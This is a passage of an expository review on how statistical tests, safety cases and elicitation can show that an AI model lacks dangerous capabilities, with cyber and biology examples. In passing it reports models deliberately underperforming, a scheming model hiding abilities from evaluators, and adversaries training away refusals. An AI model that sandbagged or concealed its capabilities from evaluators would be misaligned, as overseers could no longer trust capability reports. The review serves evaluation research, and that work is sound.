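When the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, a clean result is strong evidence for the acceptable model, because a dangerous model would have given about five harmful answers. Even a single harmful answer would favour the acceptable model. At 1 in 10,000, both models would almost certainly pass, so a clean result is very weak evidence, while one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of danger. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of about 1 in 750, a clean result is as strong evidence for the acceptable model as one harmful answer is for the dangerous model.

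Kaur uses these figures to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. For common kinds of harm, a few hundred prompts can be enough. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on 458 prompts divides the odds of danger by ten, but at a rate of 1 in 100,000 the same reduction requires 460,514 prompts. Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000. A clean result on that many prompts would not even halve the odds if the dangerous rate were below about 1 in 72,000. In such cases, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

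How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator might consider releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If it starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, it should want enough evidence to divide those odds by 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if a dangerous model would give harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts, and 92,097 if it would do so for 1 in 10,000.

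These numbers assume the dangerous model is compared with one that gives harmful answers half as often. Testing a claim that a model never gives harmful answers would instead use a comparison rate of zero, which roughly halves the number of prompts needed. Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts. If one model's rate is 1 in 100 and the other's is half that, Kaur finds that AdvBench would detect the difference only 22.6 percent of the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

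### Weighing a null result with a positive control

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio from fixed lists of prompts to any elicitation procedure, such as further training or a week of attacks by experts. Let q1 be the probability that the procedure finds the capability in a model that has it, and q0 the probability that it reports the capability in a model that lacks it. After n independent null results, the ratio is

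*((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n.*

If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, one null result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that, if dangerous models gave harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable models to 1 in 2,000. But if q1 and q0 are both 0.9, a null result is no evidence, because the procedure is just as likely to fail on either kind of model. Further training can raise both q1 and q0, since it may teach the skill to a model that lacked it. Readers therefore need the procedure's success rate on acceptable models as well as on dangerous ones.

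Evaluators can estimate q1 by running the procedure on positive controls, such as models with a planted skill. Kaur reports that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate.

Suppose a procedure finds a planted capability 60 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, and evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has the capability. Among 1,000 such models, 300 would have it and 700 would not. One run would find it in 180 models and miss it in 120. Of the 820 models with a null result, 120, or about 15 percent, would have the capability. After three independent runs, about 719 models would have only null results, and about 19 of those, or 3 percent, would have the capability.

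The fall from 15 to 3 percent depends on the runs being independent. A method that has failed once may fail again for the same reason, for example because no prompt of the kind it uses can open a particular lock. The table compares three cases that all have the same 60 percent detection rate in a single run:

| How the runs are related | After 1 null result | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
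| Every run has a fresh 60% chance | 15% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| The method can never find 3 skills in 10, and finds the others in 6 runs out of 7 | 15% | 11% | 11% |
| Repeating the method always gives the same result | 15% | 15% | 15% |

In the middle case, repeating the procedure cannot bring the probability below 11 percent, so evaluators would do better to try a different method. They can tell which case they are in by running the procedure several times on each positive control and checking whether it misses the same models each time.

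Kaur warns against counting each prompt as a trial when an expert chooses prompts based on earlier answers. An expert who tries 100 prompts this way has run one trial. To run another, someone has to start over without using what the expert learned.

The detection rate is itself uncertain. If the procedure found the skill in 6 of 10 planted models, the exact 95 percent interval for q1 would run from 26 to 88 percent. After one null result, the probability that the model has the skill could then be anywhere from 24 percent down to 5 percent. The interval also applies only to models like the planted ones, which may not include any that can tell they are being tested.

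### Deciding when to stop, and testing several capabilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a hypothesis to test statistically. Evaluators choose a threshold success rate, run a number of independent trials and count the successes. They can conclude that the true rate is below the threshold only if so few successes would be unlikely at the threshold rate. For example, 520 trials with no successes support the claim that a model succeeds less than once in 100 attempts, but not that it succeeds less than once in 1,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small to support negative findings at the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

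Such a test is valid only if evaluators fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a company needs 299 harmless answers in a row, and it discards the results and starts again whenever the model gives a harmful one. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has a 5 percent chance of passing each attempt, but about a 51 percent chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Similarly, *CELEUS* (2026) notes that an ordinary confidence interval can become invalid if evaluators keep updating it and use it to decide when to stop.

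Sequential tests let evaluators check the results after every trial. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio as results arrive. The ratio starts at 1. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, each harmless answer multiplies the ratio by about 0.991, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 10. Evaluators stop and accept the model if the ratio falls to 1/20, or reject it if the ratio reaches 20. A model that gives no harmful answers would pass after 332 prompts. One harmful answer would add about 254 prompts, and two within the first 178 would end the test in rejection. The chance of accepting a model with the dangerous rate is at most 5 percent, however long the test lasts. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, sequential testing can reduce the number of trials by up to 40 percent on average when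 the capability is absent.

Evaluators may also want to choose their next question based on earlier answers. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) allow this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the system will do badly on some group of inputs. If the system has no weak group, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that the auditor ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. An auditor who does reach 20 units has good evidence of a weakness and can stop at once, sometimes after as few as 20 observations.

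Passing the audit proves much less. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a weak group whenever one exists, a condition much like validity in Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem. A pass also covers only groups that make up at least a chosen share of all inputs, so it may not cover a weakness on one prompt in a million.

Evaluators who test more capabilities have more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and evaluators test each one with a 5 percent risk of wrongly declaring it absent. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong declaration is about 40 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, giving 0.5 percent for each capability. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that this keeps the chance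 of any wrong declaration at or below 5 percent. For a threshold of 1 in 100, the number of clean trials needed for each capability rises from 299 to 528, slightly more than the 520 prompts in AdvBench. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction for capability tests, along with the related Simes correction.

### Tests that are sensitive in the wrong place

A test suite can be thorough for mild dangers and thin for severe ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, represent this with a single scale of danger and a *test sensitivity* at each point on it, meaning the rate at which the tests detect that level of danger. They assume that tests never raise false alarms. If a model has passed a danger threshold, the probability that the tests miss this is

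*e^(−S), where S is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level.*

In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. If the sensitivity is 0.5 everywhere, then S is 2.5 for a model at level 10, and the tests miss the crossing about 8 percent of the time. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, S falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 40 percent. That chance exceeds 80 percent if the threshold lies well inside the thinly tested region. The numbers are invented, but they show why a large number of easy tests can be misleading. Tests below the threshold help evaluators anticipate that a model will cross it, but don't help them detect that it has.

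Bova and colleagues use the highest level that any test detects as a lower bound on how dangerous the model is, and leave estimating what a model cannot do to future work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and lists the inability to set upper bounds on capabilities as a fundamental limit of evaluation. A measured detection rate weakens this objection only for the kinds of model that evaluators have used as controls.

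### Prompts that resemble each other

The bound of one in 174 depends on the 520 prompts being independent, which is doubtful given how AdvBench was made. Its creators wrote 50 harmful requests by hand, then repeatedly showed a language model five of them and asked for ten new ones. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that more than 45 percent of AdvBench's entries are nearly identical to others by a strict measure of similarity. Only about 11 percent are unique by a looser measure, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse nine others with almost the same wording.

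Statisticians correct for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. If prompts come in families of size m, and answers within a family have a correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

*effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).*

If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would count as about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57 to about 1.1 percent. Kaur describes this as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the rate of harmful answers varies from family to family. With the same families and correlation, that model gives a bound of 0.82 percent. If all ten prompts in each family got the same kind of answer, the test would amount to 52 prompts and the bound would be 5.6 percent.

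Some test sets are less affected. *FUSE* (2026) checked 200 questions about hazardous subjects and found that they amounted to 162 distinct ones, so intervals that ignored the overlap were too narrow by a factor of only 1.11. But some clustering seems to be normal, since *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found it in every benchmark it examined.

Asking the model to answer each prompt several times creates another kind of dependence. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 answers, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful answer (between 0.33 and 3.09 percent) but not the share of answers that are harmful, which matters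 more to users.

### Real users and attackers

Even 520 independent prompts would support a bound only for prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in English but complies with them in another language. A million English prompts could produce no harmful answers without revealing anything about the other language. To extend the bound to real use, evaluators have to argue that the test resembles real use in the ways that matter. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies when tests on some tasks can guarantee performance across a family of tasks, and finds that the amount of testing needed depends on how much the settings differ.

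Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This shows that they do not represent ordinary use, though their creators never intended them to. They might still represent real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

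Attackers also search for prompts that work. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer half the time to one of the 520 prompts and never to the others. Its average rate is then about 1 in 1,000, and it has an even chance of passing the test. But an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed about half the time. The upper bound limits the average rate but puts almost no limit on the rate for the worst prompt. Evaluators who worry about attackers therefore need a procedure that also searches for such prompts, and they need to know its detection rate.

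A clean result on AdvBench would not show whether the model is able to produce harmful answers, even if its true rate of harmful answers were exactly zero, because most of the answers would be refusals, and a model can refuse to do something it is able to do.

### Forecasting rare answers from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address the problem of scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt can fail to produce a harmful answer and still come close. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, researchers can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to estimate how high they would go among many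 more prompts.

Jones and colleagues fit a pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and use it to predict the results of larger tests. Suppose the most dangerous 1 percent of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the most dangerous 0.1 percent have at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be about 2.7 for the top 0.01 percent and 1.8 for the top 0.001 percent. The worst prompt among 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although a test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced none.

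To check the forecasts, the researchers had a Claude model without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how dangerous the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent were. The average error was larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a standard bell-shaped distribution did so 72 percent of the time.

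Most of these tests were about the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about when the most dangerous request would succeed in more than half of attempts. The team also found that the overall risk can be high even if no single request works reliably, because small probabilities add up over many requests.

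These forecasts extrapolate from zero harmful answers in the test to larger numbers of the same kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or real use that differs from the test. Their largest extrapolations were to 1,000 times as many prompts, while chatbots receive billions of requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a serious weakness even within those limits. Using real chatbot prompts labeled as toxic in a dataset, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

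They trace such errors to several causes. Some of the error is random noise that affects every model. Some arises because the highest probabilities do not follow the assumed pattern. The forecast can also fail because the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in real use. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test with 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment with 891 usually contained at least one. A forecast from ordinary prompts cannot account for such attacks if the model's responses to those prompts carry little information about the attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases become predictable. In their main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. It may help a developer, but an outside evaluator usually has to judge the model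 as it is.

Other researchers use *importance sampling*, which makes harmful answers more common during the test and then corrects for the change. If an altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the original gives it once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an answer. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a version that searches for inputs likely to produce a rare output. On small models it worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both worked better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers to estimate how often a given prompt produces them. This could reduce the computation required to get the probabilities that Jones and colleagues need.

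These methods work only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related method that blends the original model with a second one and extrapolates from the blends. A commenter objected that the second model might favour the insult "numbskull" while the original was more likely to say "buffoon". Blending in more of the second model would then make "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the extrapolation could give a wrong estimate of how often the original model insults people.

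## The template for arguing that a model lacks cyber capability

Statistical methods can give an upper bound on how often a model succeeds at a set of test tasks. To conclude that the model could not cause harm, a developer must also argue that a model that fails these tasks would fail at a real attack. Engineers in aviation, nuclear energy and several other industries present this kind of reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

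Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases*. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An *inability argument* applies when the robber is still an infant, who could not steal the diamond even if it were unguarded. Developers of more capable systems need other arguments, such as that the robber is in jail or is firmly committed to obeying the law.

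Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. The template uses a hypothetical system, and developers would fill in their own tests and results. According to the institute's web page introducing the work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, developers already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

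The template is a form of specification-based testing in which the specification forbids an ability: the system must not make attackers significantly more dangerous.

### From the top claim to a test score

Goemans and colleagues break the top claim down in two ways. *Decomposition* splits a claim into smaller ones that together imply it. *Substitution* replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. Both depend on further assumptions. Decomposition, for example, assumes that the smaller claims leave nothing out. They also record *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

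The table shows one branch of the argument, from the top claim down to a test score. If any assumption in the last column is false, the branch no longer supports that claim.

| Step | Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Somebody has settled how much risk is acceptable |
| Type of attack | The system would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards | The developer can catch new types of attack in time |
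| Risk model | It cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher level of skill at attacking critical national infrastructure | The list of risk models includes all the important ones |
| Proxy tasks | It stays below a set score on two groups of hacking exercises | The exercises and the set scores reflect real attacks |
| Evaluation settings | It stays below that score however the evaluators run the exercises | The settings cover the ways in which an attacker would use the system |
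| Result | In automated tests with a human helper, it did not score above the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | The evaluators brought out its full ability |

The second step divides all cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that people already understand and observe, and novel ones. Nobody can test a model on a type of attack that nobody has thought of, so the claim about novel attacks, one of the two beneath the top claim, doesn't rest on any test of the model. Goemans and colleagues instead rely on the developer to monitor for novel attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. This fails if the harm comes faster than the response, if the company is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product, or if people have already downloaded copies of the model.

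A *risk model* in the template combines an attacker, a method of attack and a target. The attacker in this branch is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks on the attack. The next level up is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has the same budget but one to three years of professional experience. *Uplift* means that the system makes an attacker as capable as one at a higher level.

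Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a system that cannot help with these probably cannot help with harder ones. But tasks do not rank in the same order of difficulty for AI systems as for people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI capabilities as jagged. A model might be too unreliable to guide a beginner through a simple attack but still save an expert weeks on one difficult step.

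A *proxy task* is a safe, measurable task that stands in for a dangerous one. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. One group of exercises covers finding weaknesses and the other exploiting them. To set the passing scores, evaluators need to know how well people at each level do without the model.

The template defines uplift as equalling a higher skill level. Suppose that non-experts solve 10 percent of the exercises and apprentices solve 40 percent. A model that solves exactly 40 percent would count as giving uplift, even though it didn't score above the apprentices, while a model that solves 20 percent would appear to give none. But if web security makes up a fifth of the exercises, the second model might have solved all of those and nothing else, and it could be a serious danger to websites. Goemans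 and colleagues list this as a defeater, along with the possibility that evaluators under commercial pressure choose tasks that the model does badly on.

Evaluators can let the model work alone, have a person give it hints, or run an experiment in which people attempt the tasks with its help. They may need more than one of these settings, because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model. People in experiments may also try less hard than real attackers. If the people who use the model make little effort, it will look less dangerous than it is. Little effort from the apprentices who set the passing score has the opposite effect, because it makes that score too low.

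The last assumption concerns elicitation. Goemans and colleagues say the effort required depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for the most capable ones, evaluators should give the model tools, train it further and keep improving their methods until the gains diminish. Even then, a state might be able to train the model on a private collection of software weaknesses, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting lower passing scores. They also assume, without evidence, that the only important reasons for underestimating a model are too little effort by evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model.

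### What would make a list of risk models complete

In ordinary specification-based testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries at least one input from each. For the program that returns the smaller of two numbers, the three classes (first smaller, second smaller, equal) necessarily cover every pair, so the tester does not have to worry about a missing class.

The split between conventional and novel attacks is also complete, because every attack is one or the other, but novel attacks are impossible to test. Developers can test conventional attacks once they divide them into risk models, but logic doesn't guarantee that their list of risk models is complete. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to justify the list with published research and outside experts, and they note that governments may keep some methods of attack secret. They call uncertainty about completeness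 perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

One way to build the list is to combine existing lists of attackers, targets and methods. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this with five levels of attacker and four groups of targets, which make 20 pairs before methods are added. They reduced the combinations to nine scenarios by favouring historically common attacks and leaving out duplicates, unrealistic attacks and those where they expected AI to make little difference. None of the nine scenarios targets transport or emergency services, although these form one of the four target groups.

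Such a selection suits its purpose of estimating the main risks, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that a model cannot cause harm. Murray and colleagues give hobbyist hackers attacking critical infrastructure as an example of an unrealistic scenario. The template's example is very similar, and the evaluation should find out whether AI could make such attacks realistic. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn against this kind of circular argument, in which evaluators design a test on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability in question.

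Another approach is to list the steps that attacks have in common. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes collecting representative attacks and looking for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. If every harmful attack had to pass through at least one of a few bottlenecks, evaluators could test whether a model helps with those, without listing every attack. However, evaluators would have to show that no harmful attack avoids all of the bottlenecks. Murray and colleagues use a standard list of 14 attacker tactics, and point out that an attack may skip some, repeat others and use them in any order.

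Two teams could also list risk models independently and compare their lists. If one team lists 20, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, a formula ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. But if both teams read the same public reports, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Both teams would probably miss an attack that governments keep secret.

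Clymer and colleagues accept that evaluators will miss some routes to harm, and require only that evaluators be "sufficiently competitive" with attackers at finding them. The evaluators' list of routes therefore has to include those the stated attackers would find in the time they have, which is more realistic than listing every possible attack. A developer still has to show that a small team can compete with everyone who might misuse the model after release.

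### Negative claims in product security

Security laboratories have long tested whether products prevent things that must not happen. Under the *Common Criteria*, an international standard, accredited laboratories check products such as routers and firewalls against written security requirements. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificates. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) reviews how these evaluations go wrong, using public records and Patel's experience as an evaluator.

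Patel explains that evaluators spend most of their time trying to make bad things happen. For example, they give a device a deliberately broken security certificate and check that it refuses to connect. He finds that such negative claims are harder than positive ones to stage, to judge and to support with evidence, and he names a discipline for each difficulty. The last column of the table applies them to hacking evaluations:

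| Discipline | In a product evaluation | In a hacking evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to cause the failure | Some failures occur only in a specially modified copy of the product | Give the model the tools, prompts and training that would let it succeed if it could |
| Check that the refusal happens for the right reason | A device that rejects a broken certificate because of an unrelated error has not passed | Check that the model failed for lack of skill, and not because it declined the task or a tool crashed |
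| Show the refusal | The record of an encrypted connection shows that it closed after a wrong password, but not why | Keep full transcripts and let outsiders review them |

Goemans and colleagues address each discipline by asking for thorough elicitation, a second review of the results, and independent review of the transcripts. But the second and third disciplines are harder to apply to a model than to a router. A router follows a rule when it rejects bad certificates, and its makers can have it record the reason for each rejection, as Patel recommends. A model that lacks a skill has no such rule, so reviewers have to infer why it failed from its attempts. If the transcript shows that the model found the weakness and then mistyped a command, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

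The closest parallel in Patel's review is the requirement that some products show that no copy of a deleted encryption key survives. Flash memory moves data around to spread wear, so a command to erase a key may appear to succeed while a copy remains elsewhere. Patel describes this as asking the manufacturer to prove a negative on hardware that wasn't designed to support the proof. Developers who claim that a model lacks a skill have a similar problem, because neural networks weren't designed to let people check what they contain.

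Unlike AI evaluators, Common Criteria evaluators also have a published document that lists the requirements for each category of product and the tests for each requirement, so they know when they have finished. But a certified product can still have weaknesses. Many evaluations look only for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. More demanding evaluations can miss flaws too. Researchers found one, known as ROCA, in chips that had been certified as resistant to highly capable attackers.

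Patel doubts that this method can extend to machine learning components. The method goes through a list of claims one at a time, but a trained model's behaviour is not a list, and people typically discover its failures after the fact. His review is qualitative and gives no failure rates. His own experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, so it is better evidence of how negative tests go wrong than of how often they do.

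### Whether evaluations can set an upper bound

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, raise a more basic objection in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a success establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, but no number of failures establishes an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the model's best performance. Somebody may later find a method that gets better results.

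In the main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the weaknesses of one common type on a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers working on Project Naptime then gave the same model a better *scaffold*, the program that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and 100 percent when it could try repeatedly. If a developer had set the passing score at 50 percent, the first result would have suggested that the model was safe.

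Barnett and Thiergart give further reasons why tests may understate a model's abilities:

- A model with part of a dangerous skill may learn the rest from material in its prompt.
- Evaluators can train a model on known types of attack to see how well it performs, but have no examples of types that people have not discovered.
- A model may have unfamiliar combinations of knowledge. One that learned from genetic data as well as text, for example, might notice biological threats that people miss.

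Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators could, in principle, show that a model does not increase the risk of misuse if they were better than attackers at finding and exploiting every way to cause harm with it. Evaluators may have access to versions of the model without safety training, and they can train it specifically for dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model. Evaluators lose this advantage if attackers can obtain the model's weights. They can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not states, whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important ways to cause harm or fail to bring out a model's full ability.

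The AI Security Institute thinks the template gives a "good and indicative argument" for systems with low enough capabilities. The institute expects confidence in the argument to fall as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger protection. Near that level, small errors matter more, whether in the choice of tasks, the passing score or the assumption that the model is performing as well as it can. Developers of more capable systems would have to argue that safeguards prevent misuse. They would still need to argue that the model cannot do some things, such as cause harm on its own initiative.

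Both positions make the strength of the conclusion depend on the attacker, and both treat hidden ability as a more serious problem in more capable models. Barnett and Thiergart deny that anyone can put an upper bound on everything a model could ever do, but Goemans and colleagues need to bound only what a stated attacker could get from it in a realistic setting. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this narrower bound may be possible in principle. The template does not cover the danger of an AI system acting on its own, and Barnett and Thiergart say the narrower bound is not enough in that case, because the system might use abilities that no person managed to bring out.

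The institute regards a low score as good evidence that a model lacks a capability when the model is far from the danger level, while Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed test is not strong evidence on its own. How much a low score shows depends largely on how far better elicitation could raise it. Clymer and colleagues take a position close to the institute's and ask developers to demonstrate a *margin of safety*. They consider GPT-2, an early, very weak language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they say the margin has to be large, because later improvements such as better scaffolds could make AI systems dangerous.

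The Naptime result shows that developers cannot measure this margin by subtracting a model's score from the passing score, because a better scaffold closed a gap of 45 percentage points. Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even very simple hacking exercises, with good tools and many attempts, probably has a large margin. If it solves the simple ones and some of the hard ones, it may need only a better scaffold to succeed at the dangerous task. The inability argument is therefore reasonable for very weak models and amateur attackers, but it relies on past experience of how much scores have risen with better methods.

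Clymer and colleagues also expect the argument to stop working as models become more useful. They estimate that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that evaluators look for.

### Later uses and revisions

The AI Security Institute invited organisations to apply the template to real systems. Barrett and colleagues used it in 2025 to study how confident a developer could be in the conclusion. They developed the part on novel attacks, which Goemans and colleagues had only outlined. In their example, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. If this depends on three independent conditions with probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent, the claim has a 43 percent chance of being true. Any doubt about the reasoning that connects the conditions to the claim would lower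 that figure further.

The full version of this small part of the argument has seven components. To be 95 percent confident in the claim, the developer would need to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to achieve, especially for predictions about how executives would behave in an emergency. Several independent arguments for the same claim might help, because the claim could still be supported if one of them failed.

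Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates ranged from 62 to 73 percent. The eighth defeater, that a scheming model could avoid revealing its abilities when evaluators trained it further, was put at 19 percent. These numbers deserve little weight, because they came from 50 simulated experts, all copies of one small language model, GPT-4o-mini. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on a safety case to deal with most of the defeaters.

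The risk that monitoring might miss a novel attack may be harder to remove. Somebody has to estimate that risk before accepting it, but nobody can estimate the damage from a type of attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into making society's systems resilient to attacks that the developer did not foresee.

The template has another gap, which Goemans and colleagues identified themselves. It counts uplift only when attackers become more skilled, and ignores increases in how often they attack. Murray and colleagues address this by estimating yearly damage, multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For example, if 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of causing $200,000 of damage, the expected damage is $10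 million a year. If AI let them make 30 attempts each, the expected damage would rise to $30 million without any increase in skill.

The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, and all four quantities contributed to the increases across the scenarios. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, and simulated experts estimated it for the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

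Some later work uses a looser idea of inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for arguments that a system's own behaviour limits the risk. It includes both the argument that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" and the argument that safety training makes a model refuse forbidden requests. Goemans and colleagues kept these apart by requiring their claim to hold without safeguards, since a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draws on safety practice in other industries to rethink such arguments, with a case study on deceptive models and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

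Models have improved on the kind of test that the template relies on. Goemans and colleagues suggested that developers could draw exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of them in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent, and Claude 4.5 solved 60 percent. A safety case based on a low score would therefore have needed a new argument within a few model generations.

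*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites 2025 warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models. A developer in that position can no longer rely on an inability argument for that capability and has to show that its safeguards are strong enough.

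## OpenAI's worst-case training of its open-weight model

Safeguards offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train away the refusals and run the model without filters or monitoring. The developer then needs an inability argument that holds even after someone has tried to make the model more dangerous. OpenAI tried to make such an argument for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models released in August 2025. Before the release, it trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and used the result to estimate what an adversary could achieve. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

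### Training the model to be dangerous

Developers of other open-weight models estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker might not use the released version unchanged. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about 0 percent because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts, who got about 20 percent.

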